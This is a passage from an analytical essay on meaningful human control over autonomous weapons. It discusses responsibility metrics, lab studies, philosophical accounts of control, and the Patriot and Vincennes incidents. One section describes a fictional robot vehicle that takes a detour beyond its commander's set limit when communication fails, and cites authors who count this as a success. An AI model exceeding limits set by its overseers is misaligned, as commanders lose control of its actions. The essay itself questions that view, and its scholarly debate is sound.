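Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simplified weapon that detects objects and classifies each as a target or not. The operator has a separate source of information, such as a camera if the machine uses radar, and makes the final decision. Sensitivity is how well the operator or the machine can tell targets from other objects. The model assumes that the operator knows how well the machine performs and combines the two sources optimally.

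Under these assumptions, the operator's share depends mostly on the ratio of the two sensitivities. If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the share falls below 20 per cent, and at more than three times it is close to zero, because a sensible operator mostly does what the machine recommends. A high share doesn't imply a capable operator. The share is 40 to 60 per cent when the operator and machine are equally good, but 60 to 80 per cent when they are equally poor, because poor advice gives the operator little reason to change a decision.

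The operator's share also rises when the operator and the machine's designers disagree about values. Suppose that the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, but its designers weighed a missed target against a wrongful attack very differently than the operator does. The operator's share can then rise from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, because even accurate advice is less useful to the operator when it is based on someone else's priorities.

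This model gives the same share to an operator in the loop, who must approve each attack, and an operator on the loop, who can only stop one. Both have the final say, and the model leaves out time, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge. It therefore doesn't distinguish level 5 from level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In practice, the two arrangements can produce quite different shares, because an operator with only two seconds to veto an attack will often fail to do so.

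They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", since the person may add almost nothing. The argument is sound for an ideal operator in a stable situation. But if the operator gets tired, or the enemy starts to disguise its vehicles, someone has to estimate the probabilities again.

### The operator who flips a coin

The score measures influence and not the quality of that influence. Suppose that the system in the worked case judges 1,000 objects, recommends attacking 500 of them, and is wrong about 25 objects in each half. These five operators all have full authority over the outcome:

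| Operator | Share | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0 | 50 |
| Corrects every mistake and changes nothing else | 0.29 | 0 |
| Overrules 5% of the advice at random | 0.29 | 95 |
| Flips a coin and ignores the advice | 1 | 500 |
| Always does the opposite of the advice | 0 | 950 |

An operator who decides by flipping a coin gets a perfect score on this measure, because the machine has no effect on the outcome. But the operator isn't in control in any sense worth having, since nothing in the procedure depends on whether the object is a tank or a bus. A careful operator gets the same score as a random one, even though the random one nearly doubles the system's errors.

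A low score can also mislead. If the machine and the operator both judge targets perfectly, they will always agree, and the operator's share will be 0 even if the operator never looks at the machine's advice. This happens because the formula measures how well the machine's output predicts the outcome, not how much the machine caused it, and the two can differ. If an operator refuses every attack, the outcome is never uncertain, so the share is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, even though that operator exercises a great deal of control.

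Douer and Meyer's weapon model assumes an operator who is trying to get the right answer, which excludes one who decides by flipping a coin. The problem arises when someone calculates the score from real records and treats it as evidence of good control. Investigators could tell most of the rows in the table apart by counting how many of the operator's departures from the advice were correct, provided they can later find out what the targets were.

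An average over many decisions also can't show what a person contributed to one particular strike. Douer and Meyer's *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds three measures for analysing past events, two of which apply to a single interaction.

### What people did in the laboratory

Real operators may not use advice as well as the model assumes. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments that tested this with students in Tel Aviv. The participants played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed a classification system's verdict, and the participant then accepted or rejected the item. A correct decision earned a point, rejecting a good item lost one,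 and accepting a defective item lost two.

The first experiment had 60 participants. For half of them, the lengths overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart, and the other half had an easier task. Each participant made 100 decisions with a system that was right about 69 per cent of the time and 100 with one that was right about 87 per cent of the time. Douer and Meyer then compared the share their model predicted with the share they calculated from what participants did.

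| Participant | System | Predicted share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

When the less accurate participants worked with the accurate system, they contributed almost four times as much as they should have, which made the results worse. Their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3, so they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the system's light. Douer and Meyer think these participants overestimated their own ability. This group would count as a success if the goal were for operators to have a large share in the outcome.

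The second experiment put 30 new participants in the same weak position, with two accurate systems. One was set to weigh mistakes as the participants did. With this system, the participants' observed share was 43 per cent, against a predicted 12 per cent, very close to the first result. The other system was set to miss almost no defects, so it also rejected 65 per cent of the good items. As the model predicted, participants relied on this system much less, and their observed share was 85 per cent, against a predicted 73 per cent.

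Across the six conditions, the predicted and observed averages had a correlation of 0.98. This shows only that the model gets the order and relative spacing of the averages roughly right. Its predictions can still be much too high or too low, as they were twice when weak participants used a strong system with similar priorities. Weapon operators may often be in that position as software improves.

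Participants also rated their own contribution in a questionnaire, and their average ratings closely tracked the observed shares, with a correlation of 0.943. But they seem to have reached these ratings indirectly. In a statistical analysis, the strongest factor in the ratings was how good the system seemed, and the participant's actual contribution mattered less. This suggests that operators who misjudge their software will also misjudge their own part in the result. The students learned after every decision whether they had been right, but people who approve strikes may find out much later or never.

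### Measuring meaningful control in teams

Recent experiments have tried to measure meaningful human control, a more demanding standard than influence. The standard comes from the debate on weapons and requires people's control to be substantial and informed. Researchers disagree about what satisfies it, so anyone measuring it has to choose which signs to look for.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, measured three kinds of control. Subjective control is whether people feel in control, normative control is whether the team's decisions follow official guidelines, and moral control is whether the decisions match the person's own values. Twenty-one people without medical training played a doctor in a simulated pandemic and assigned patients to three intensive-care beds, six ward beds or treatment at home. They first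 worked alone. In later rounds, in random order, software advised them, shared the patients with them, or decided about all the patients according to instructions they had given in advance.

The three measures produced different results. Compliance with the guidelines varied with team design and was highest when people and software divided the patients between them. Ratings of control did not differ significantly between the rounds. The measure of moral control failed because the decisions showed no relation to the values participants had stated beforehand.

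Compliance was supposed to measure control, but it was lowest when participants worked alone. They had complete control in that round on any measure of influence, because nobody else was making decisions. Lack of practice may partly explain the result, since everyone did the solo round first. But compliance measures whether decisions meet someone's standard, and a team can meet it without the person controlling anything. Van den Bosch and colleagues recognise this and call compliance a weak measure. Douer and Meyer's score has the opposite defect, since it would give the coin-flipper the highest score.

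The explanations operators receive also affect how much they intervene. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) had 72 participants supervise software agents in a simulated fire. The agents predicted how morally sensitive each decision was, then either made it or passed it to the participant, who could take decisions back. Measured meaningful human control was higher when the agent assigned fewer decisions to itself. Participants also took back more decisions when the agents explained the possible consequences, especially in sensitive situations. A scale of autonomy levels would not show this difference, because all participants had the same power to intervene.

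Feelings of control matched behaviour least well in a driving simulator study. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 drivers supervise a car that sometimes steered toward a motorcyclist without warning. They predicted fifteen links between what drivers did and how they rated the experience, and confirmed only one. The more a driver and the automation pulled the steering wheel against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them, although the car was following a recorded path and had no understanding of the driver.

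Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failures also reported more control, the opposite of the prediction. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may make drivers feel more in charge. With fifteen tests, this result (p = 0.014) could easily be due to chance, though the one about steering (p = 0.001) is harder to dismiss. Even so, the study gives little reason to use drivers' feeling of control in place of measuring what they did.

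None of these experiments involved weapons, and all the participants were volunteers in simulations. Military researchers have begun to build their own tests. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* presents STAR-SKY, a testbed for studying when to shift tasks between people and machines as workload, fatigue and trust change, and reports initial data from a pilot study.

### The people who are not at the console

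All of these measures focus on one person at work. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) argues that control over a military system comes from many people over a long period. It cites an analysis that divides the decisions leading up to an attack into 24 stages, starting with the political decision to go to war. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) makes a similar point about drone swarms in disaster response, arguing that people need to be able to understand and contest what the system does during design and review as well as use.

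Douer and Meyer's formula, as applied to the weapon, leaves these other people out because entropy measures variation, and a setting that stays the same in every case doesn't vary. For the missile that searches for one model of tank, the operator's share in picking out a particular tank after launch is 0, and the planners' share doesn't appear at all. The formula treats the pattern and search area the planners chose as part of the machine, so it counts their contribution as the machine's.

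An analyst could in principle include the planners by comparing many missions with different settings. The analyst would need records of how the missile behaves under each setting, and would have to decide whose choices to count.

The triage experiment did test one kind of prior control, in the round where the software followed participants' instructions. Compliance with the guidelines was lower in that round than in the other two rounds with software, and Van den Bosch and colleagues take this as a sign that prior control contributes little. The experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim. Participants gave their instructions by answering at most eight questions about age, gender, marital status and profession, and the software combined the answers with a simple points system for symptoms and fitness. Unlike the missile's planners, participants could not limit which patients the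 software handled or tell it when to stop.

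## Can a weapon be independent and still under human control?

A weapon can become more independent while people gain control over what it hits. If a crew fires an unguided rocket at a tank, the rocket can't correct its course, so a gust of wind or a sharp turn by the tank can make it hit something else. If the crew fires a missile that steers itself toward the tank they chose, the weapon is more independent in flight, and their choice is more likely to determine what it hits. People often treat independence and control as opposite ends of one scale, however, and assume that they no longer control whatever a weapon does by itself. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation encourage this view, because the person does less at each step.

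The trade-off is harder to avoid when the weapon also selects the target. If only control exercised at the time counts, a weapon that selects and attacks a target while no one is acting is by definition not under human control. So the answer depends on whether prior control also counts, and on how long it lasts after people release the weapon.

### Where the demand for meaningful control came from

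The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. In March 2013 a British defence minister promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published the next month, quoted this promise alongside a 2011 doctrine note from the same ministry, which described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, without asking anyone. The ministry thought this would be legal if the controlling system applied the laws of war properly.

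The promise and the doctrine are compatible if setting up a mission counts as control, because someone always sets up the mission. Article 36 considered this insufficient and called for meaningful control over individual attacks. Operators and planners would need to know the target area, why a particular object had been suggested as a target, the mission's purpose, and the weapon's immediate and later effects there. An operator would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the result.

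Formal approval alone doesn't meet this standard. Article 36 (2015) wrote that control must be more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer prompt. Elsewhere, it describes control as people making legal decisions and reasoning morally about each attack. A weapon with very little independence can therefore still fail to meet the standard.

The test's implications for highly independent weapons are less clear because they depend on what counts as one attack. According to the 2013 paper, a single attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought about the target, context and effects. If one attack can last an hour and cover every tank in a valley, a person could start it with one action and walk away.

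The phrase soon spread without the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR found that people applied it to weapons, to their critical functions and to attacks. Some took it to mean that a person must make every critical decision, while others thought reliable and predictable design could be enough. The expert group in Geneva has since changed its wording to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as *Meaningful Human Command* notes, but people can read the new phrase both ways too.

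### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops a philosophical theory of what makes control meaningful. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which is about people, not machines. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes, as long as they have "guidance control" over what they do. Guidance control requires two things of the process that leads a person to act.

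The process has to respond to reasons, which means that in a fair range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Someone with severe agoraphobia who sees a stranger collapse in the street may know that they should help and still be unable to go outside. The process also has to be the person's own, which means they have taken responsibility for it, see that it affects the world, and understand that others may blame or praise them for the results. People who settle an important matter by tossing a coin own the result because they knew what they were relying on. An operator who flips a coin to decide on each target therefore meets the ownership condition but not the reasons condition.

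Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act. A commander who sends out a weapon acts partly through its sensors and software, so the whole chain has to meet the conditions of reason-responsiveness and ownership. They call their versions of these conditions *tracking* and *tracing*, respectively.

A system tracks human moral reasons if its behaviour would change when the relevant reasons changed. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have varied with the facts. For a targeting system and the presence of children, tracking requires that:

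- if children were at the target, the system would register them
- if no children were there, the system would not register any
- in each case, the system's behaviour would follow the reasons that the relevant people have for attacking or holding back.

A good record is not enough to show that a system is tracking the right property. Researchers once trained image software that accurately told wolves from huskies, then discovered that it was relying on snow in the background. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in them, so the software would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

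The people whose reasons matter can be designers, programmers, commanders or lawmakers rather than the operators. Their reasons can also be bad, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

The tracing condition requires at least one person, somewhere in the system's design or use, who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Philosophers usually illustrate tracing with drunk drivers, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but are responsible because they decided to drink when they knew they would drive. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, no one meets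 the tracing condition, even though everyone is acting in good faith.

Neither condition requires anyone to act at the moment of the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people can have control in the morally relevant sense despite distance, delay and a great deal of technology between them and the effect. They also say that being in the loop is not enough, because an operator may have too little information or too few options to influence what matters.

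They nevertheless doubt that autonomous weapons meet the tracking condition. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and to refrain from attacking when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. They think robotic systems cannot follow this reasoning and adapt poorly to surroundings where a person may be a civilian, a fighter, or a civilian who only appears to be taking part in armed resistance. So a weapon that starts attacks unsupervised in such a place is not under meaningful human control.

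They also have doubts about tracing. The legal scholar Mark Roorda had argued that NATO's procedures for choosing and approving targets already keep autonomous weapons under control. In his view, commanders who follow the procedures use the weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and commanders who don't are clearly at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a procedure can make commanders responsible without giving them the understanding they need to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can obey the law in a particular place, whether staff could switch it off in time, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

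One of their examples makes it hard to say whose reasons count. A commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They regard this weapon as under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. If a more scrupulous commander sent the same weapon to the same place, falsely believing that it would spare civilians, it would behave identically, but on their account it would be out of control. The verdict changes because control is a relation between a weapon and someone's purposes, and the purposes are different. Nobody can therefore establish whether a weapon is under control by examining only the weapon.

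Under their theory, people can also achieve tracking by changing a system's surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself. They leave open the possibility that highly autonomous weapons can stay under meaningful control, given technical and institutional advances and the right restrictions on their use.

### Setting rules and carrying them out

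Wood (2026) argues that such restrictions can already keep a weapon under human control, even if no one can guide or override it after release. In Wood's view, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask too much when they require a weapon to track moral reasons. International law doesn't require this of any weapon, and people control many devices that can't do it.

Wood's example is an office thermostat set to 72 degrees Fahrenheit (about 22 degrees Celsius). A colleague whose medical condition makes cold rooms dangerous is coming to a meeting. This is a moral reason to keep the office warm, but the thermostat can't detect it. Wood then imagines a more autonomous thermostat that estimates how warm its owner feels and improves with experience. It lowers the temperature because the owner has put on a thick sweater, and the owner can change the settings only early in the morning. Wood concludes that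 if the colleague suffers, the owner has been forgetful, but the thermostat was under meaningful human control all along.

The example shows that people can control a device that doesn't respond to all their reasons. It is less convincing as an example of *meaningful* control, since an owner who remembers the colleague at noon can do nothing about the temperature. Wood also holds that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land. That kind of control would do little to protect people nearby. Elsewhere Wood also requires users to understand a system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will bring about, and to know how to narrow the range of outcomes.

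Wood explains where this control lies using a distinction from Sean Welsh. People define the rules a weapon follows in the "policy loop", and the weapon or a person carries them out in the "firing loop". A fire-and-forget missile leaves people out of the firing loop, but they are in the policy loop if they chose its target pattern, search area and time limit. Wood thinks the policy loop is the one that matters for meaningful control.

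Wood argues that requiring a person in the firing loop for every attack would be a ban in disguise. It would rule out missile defences that have to react faster than people can, along with anti-tank mines and fire-and-forget missiles. Even a shell that scatters several warheads could fail the requirement if each strike counted as a separate attack, although in the laws of war an "attack" can be a larger concerted effort. Wood acknowledges that Article 36 called openly for a ban, so "disguise" is a little unfair to it. But anyone who accepts ship defences and anti-tank mines needs to explain why prior control is enough for them and not for other weapons.

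Wood's main military example is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its handlers know this, so they keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it at night, when tanks may be moving but farmers are probably at home. They can also add a camera and require all the sensors to agree, which makes the weapon less likely to mistake a bulldozer for a tank. On soft ground, where even a tank causes little vibration, they might switch off the vibration sensor so that the weapon can still find targets. They can load a list of markings it must never attack, set the software's confidence threshold, limit the weapon's range and explosive charge, and have it shut down after an hour.

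A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of time can affect what the weapon hits. Suppose the weapon reacts only to running engines, can't tell a bulldozer from a tank, and randomly strikes one of the vehicles it detects.

| Situation in the search area | Tanks running | Bulldozers running | Chance of hitting a bulldozer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 9 | 3 | 25% |
| Night | 9 | 0 | 0% |
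| Night, with one bulldozer working late | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| The same night, after the tanks have left | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The weapon is identical and equally independent in all four rows. Its handlers cut the expected risk from 25 per cent to zero by choosing the night, without adding any human input during the attack. This is a good reason to reject the idea that control always falls as independence rises.

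It also brings Wood closer to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven than the dispute suggests. The weapon alone doesn't track the difference between tanks and bulldozers, but until release the weapon and its handlers together do, because the handlers wouldn't have sent it if they had expected bulldozers. After release the weapon has to track the difference by itself, and the bottom two rows show what happens if the facts change.

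### Extending a will or offloading it

Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people offload it. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and sends a weapon that can do so, each strike carries out what the soldier wanted. A mistaken strike on a bulldozer does not change this if the soldier knew of the risk and took precautions. Wood compares the soldier to one who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians may be inside.

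Wood's typical example of offloading is a decision-support system, software that recommends targets and leaves the formal decision to a person. The recommendation comes first and frames the person's later thinking. People also tend to trust software more than they should. If they defer to it, Wood argues, they stop acting as moral agents and become "cogs in a machine", even though they press every button themselves. The user of an autonomous weapon, by contrast, has to think about the targets, the bystanders and the limits in advance, because there will be no chance to do so later. Software that only makes recommendations may therefore weaken human control more than a weapon that attacks by itself.

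People can offload decisions to decision-support software. An operator who always agrees with the software contributes nothing by Douer and Meyer's measure, however many strikes the operator approves. But Wood compares a careful commander using an autonomous weapon with a careless analyst using decision-support software. A careless commander could also offload the decision, by releasing an autonomous weapon with its factory settings, and a careful analyst could form a view of the target before looking at the software's recommendation. Wood accepts that design and training can make decision-support software better or worse in this respect. The distinction between extending and offloading seems sound, but it describes how people use a system more than what kind of system it is.

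### Less room for moral agency

Wood assumes that people can still stand back from their weapons, decide what they want, and choose a tool for it. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz rejects this assumption for weapons that depend on AI. She argues that when people work inside a network of sensors, databases and screens, the network influences what they notice, what they regard as an option, and how much time they think they have.

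Schwarz also relies on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, but concludes that AI targeting makes their conditions very hard to meet. To own a decision, a person must know enough to foresee the likely results and be free of undue influence. AI targeting restricts this because people working with fast software fall back on quick, automatic judgement and tend to accept the software's recommendations. They also can't see how it reached its conclusion, and they have little time. The U.S. Army's ATLAS programme, for example, aimed to let ground vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand. ATLAS presents a list of "objects of interest" and leaves the choice to the crew, but the faster process gives the crew less time to reconsider.

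Schwarz argues that an operator who receives a questionable order from a human commander may know something about the commander's background, training and prejudices, and so have grounds to challenge it. The operator usually has no comparable knowledge of the data behind a program's recommendation. Training might help, but Schwarz points out that AI systems need frequent updates, so what an operator has learned about a system may soon be out of date.

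Much of this supports Wood. Schwarz's main examples, ATLAS and a Pentagon programme called Project Maven that finds targets in drone footage, leave the firing to a person. Wood also considers such systems a danger to human control. Lack of time during an attack is also less of a problem for Wood's planners, who can think beforehand. How much operators defer to machines, and whether their involvement makes attacks more accurate, are empirical questions. The more serious difficulty for Wood is that the planners may not understand how the software works either.

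Wood's handlers can keep their weapon away from bulldozers because they know it confuses bulldozers with tanks. They couldn't do this if the weapon had an undiscovered flaw like the wolf software's. If most tanks in its training pictures stood in mud, for example, it might have learned to recognise tanks partly by the churned mud around them, and the handlers wouldn't know to avoid muddy school car parks. Limits on place and time would still reduce the harm, since a weapon can't hit a school outside its range. But those limits wouldn't target the flaw itself, because people can't design precautions around a mistake they haven't discovered.

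Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field and admits that opaque software may be unpredictable. Wood regards this unpredictability as a failure to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets rather than a loss of control, and compares it to the fragments of a grenade, whose exact paths no one can predict. The comparison isn't very close, because soldiers know roughly how many fragments there are and how far they travel, but may not know how often an opaque target-recognition program will go wrong or in which direction. And if control requires people to reasonably foresee what a system will do, as Wood also maintains, they cannot control a system if its software is too opaque for that.

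### When the plan goes out of date

Planners who understand their weapon perfectly can still be wrong about conditions at the target by the time it strikes. Tan's tank formation, which had dispersed before the drones arrived, is one example, and the bulldozer on the late shift is another. Wood accepts that a larger gap between release and impact requires greater precautions, but denies that distance or delay is a problem in itself.

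The size of the gap matters a great deal, though. Suppose that planners have checked an area and found no civilian vehicles, and that each hour afterwards there is an independent 2 per cent chance that one drives in. The chance that their information is still right after *t* hours is 0.98 to the power *t*. For a missile that searches for ten minutes, the risk that the information has gone out of date is about 0.3 per cent. The risk is 4 per cent after two hours, 38 per cent after a day and 77 per cent after three days. The planners' control over the ten-minute missile is almost as good as direct control, but with a weapon that searches for days, they have mostly lost control over what it will encounter by the third day.

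Time limits are an obvious answer, and UNIDIR cites two treaties that set them. A 1907 treaty limits how long unanchored sea mines may stay active, and a later one does the same for anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance. UNIDIR also asks whether such limits would work for autonomous weapons on long missions at sea, where communication may be impossible. A crew could reactivate the weapon at the end of each period, and it would be hard to verify that a weapon out of contact had stopped. Limits on where a weapon may be used have a different weakness, because armies have often used weapons in settings they weren't designed for.

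UNIDIR also distinguishes between predicting what a weapon will do and predicting what will happen as a result. Planners may be certain that a weapon will dive at the first radar signal of a given type, but not know that the enemy has moved the radar onto the roof of a hospital. Testing can improve the first kind of prediction, but the second needs current information about the target area, which a weapon with no communications can't receive.

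### Control by an organisation

One account of meaningful human control places it at two levels, because control over an attack is spread across many people. At the operational level, military staff choose and approve targets, estimate civilian harm and select weapons. At the design level, engineers build systems that respond to the staff's intentions and behave in ways someone can trace and explain.

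The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof illustrates the operational level with an example that isn't about autonomous weapons. A fighter pilot flies at night, in heavy rain and thick cloud, to bomb a military compound. Other people have already identified the compound, checked that attacking it is lawful, estimated the civilian harm and chosen GPS-guided bombs. The pilot never sees the target. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot agrees, and the bombs guide themselves. A person is in the loop, but most of the control lies with people who did their work before take-off. Replacing the pilot with an autonomous aircraft would remove little of the human control over the attack.

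The two levels depend on each other. Staff can set sensible limits for a weapon only if its engineers have told them what it can't do, and engineers can build in the right restrictions only if they know how staff will use it. According to the two-level account, full autonomy is unproblematic when both levels work properly, and may even increase control. Even on this account, such control is easiest for attacks from the air on targets chosen in advance. A weapon on the ground constantly meets new situations, so planning may not be enough to control it.

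Spreading control across an organisation also makes the tracing condition harder to meet, because the organisation can contain all the necessary knowledge without any one person having enough of it.

*Meaningful Human Command* proposes replacing control with "mission command", which armies already practise among people. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves them to work out how. Hepworth, Assaad, Wyatt and Abbass would extend this to machines. They take the term "meaningful human command" from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who compared instructions for autonomous systems to the directives that patients write in advance about their medical care. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as requiring direct oversight and the ability to intervene. They object that this wastes the speed of autonomous systems and fails when an enemy jams the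 radio link.

They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes. The commander chooses one with partial cover and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. When dust could reveal its position, the vehicle slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and stays within its limits. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway along it.

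Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success because the vehicle departed from an instruction to serve the commander's larger purpose, as a good subordinate would. That seems right for an ambulance. But they also mean their proposal to cover autonomous weapons, and the case is more troubling if the vehicle is a weapon and the 5 per cent limit is the edge of the area in which it may attack. The limit failed just when the commander couldn't be reached, which is when prior control is the only human control available.

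This proposal and Wood's both defend highly autonomous systems, but they differ on whether people must be able to foresee what a weapon will do. Wood wants people to narrow what a weapon can do until they can foresee the outcome. Mission command gives a subordinate room to do things the commander did not foresee, and Hepworth and colleagues admit that predicting the machine's actions may be impossible in some situations. Among people, trust and shared experience justify that freedom. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not carry over to machines, and propose relying on confidence in the machines' tested performance instead. That confidence is reasonable for situations like those in the tests, but commanders most need subordinates to take initiative in situations that nobody expected.

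### Four combinations

Prior control can therefore be substantial, but it depends on what people knew at release and how soon afterwards the weapon acts. In the table below, independence means how far the weapon selects and attacks targets without human input after release. Control means how far people's informed reasons determine what it attacks, regardless of when they exercise that control.

| | Little human control | Substantial human control |
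|---|---|---|
| **Low independence** | An armed drone that needs approval for each strike, whose operator approves every target the software proposes without being able to check it | A remotely piloted drone, such as the British Reaper, whose crew has watched the target and can call off the strike |
| **High independence** | A sea mine that releases a torpedo at passing ships, left in a busy strait for months | An anti-tank missile that searches for ten minutes in a small area where its crew has just seen only enemy tanks |

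Each weapon's place in the table depends on how people use it. The missile would move to the left if its crew fired it into an area they had not observed, and the Reaper would too if its crew had only ten seconds and a blurred picture. The mine could move somewhat to the right if the navy that laid it had closed the strait to civilian shipping and set the mine to disarm itself after a day. A rule that limited only independence would apply equally to the mine and the missile, and would not affect the operator who approves everything.

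## Does human involvement make attacks more accurate and more lawful?

One reason to keep weapons under human control is that people may prevent mistakes. If that is the only reason, human control is worth having only to the extent that it makes attacks more accurate or more lawful. Accidents, experiments and recent wars offer some evidence on whether it does.

An attack is accurate if it hits what someone aimed at, and lawful if the attackers meet their duties under the law of war. Distinction forbids attacks aimed at civilians, and proportionality forbids attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If they doubt whether a school is in military use, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires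 them to presume it is not. The United States has signed that treaty but not ratified it.

Accuracy doesn't guarantee lawfulness. A pilot who deliberately flies a drone into a crowded market commits a crime even though the drone hits its target. But a crew that bombs a tank and kills a passer-by may have broken no law, if it took precautions and the harm it expected was not excessive.

### Human judgement and machine calm

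People who see the human as a safeguard argue first that humans can interpret context. A person may realise that a man with a rifle is guarding goats, or that soldiers walking toward a position are trying to surrender. Planners can't list every such situation in advance, so fulfilling the duty to cancel an attack seems to require someone who can recognise reasons to cancel that nobody foresaw.

They also argue that it is hard to predict what machines will do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for weapons to be both reliable and predictable. A reliable weapon rarely goes wrong, and a predictable one behaves as people expect in given circumstances. Suppose two programs each misidentify 1 per cent of vehicles. The first makes scattered mistakes, while the second mistakes every ambulance with a roof rack for a rocket launcher. The two are equally reliable, but the second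 is less predictable unless its handlers know about the flaw. Every copy of the second program will also make the same mistake, whereas a thousand soldiers rarely would.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin wrote that he expected robots to behave better than human soldiers, though not perfectly. Soldiers get frightened, angry and tired, and he cited a survey of American troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians. He argued that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain, and that it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can.

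Some of this advantage comes from removing people from danger rather than from the decision. The pilot of an armed drone is also safe and can wait before firing. Being calm doesn't help a machine tell a farmer from a fighter, either, and a machine lacks the pity that sometimes leads soldiers to hold back. But Arkin is right to compare these weapons with the soldiers they would replace, because a weapon that makes mistakes may still be better than a frightened young soldier.

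### Two air-defence disasters

The U.S. Army's Patriot and the U.S. Navy's AEGIS are similar systems that track aircraft and missiles and guide interceptors toward them. Both can fire automatically unless an operator stops them, or leave the decision to fire to an operator. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024) compares how the two services trained people to use them.

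In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18, killing three people. According to Breaking Defense (2017), these were two of only 11 Patriot launches, and the F-18 was shot down after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control. The Army had made automatic engagement the default and trained crews with rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was waiting for approval and an operator approved a wrongly identified target. The Army psychologist John Hawley, quoted in Breaking Defense, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

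The US Navy taught its crews to rely more on their own judgement. In July 1988, after warnings of a possible attack, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats when an Iranian airliner took off nearby. The ship's AEGIS combat system, according to Kahn and colleagues, correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

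Unlike the Patriot operators, who trusted a wrong identification, the Vincennes crew disregarded a correct one. Arkin used the Vincennes as an example of how people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. The case shows that giving people the final say can make the result worse, but AEGIS might not have spared the airliner on its own, since in automatic mode it fires at anything that meets criteria set by its crew.

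### Experiments with advice on targets

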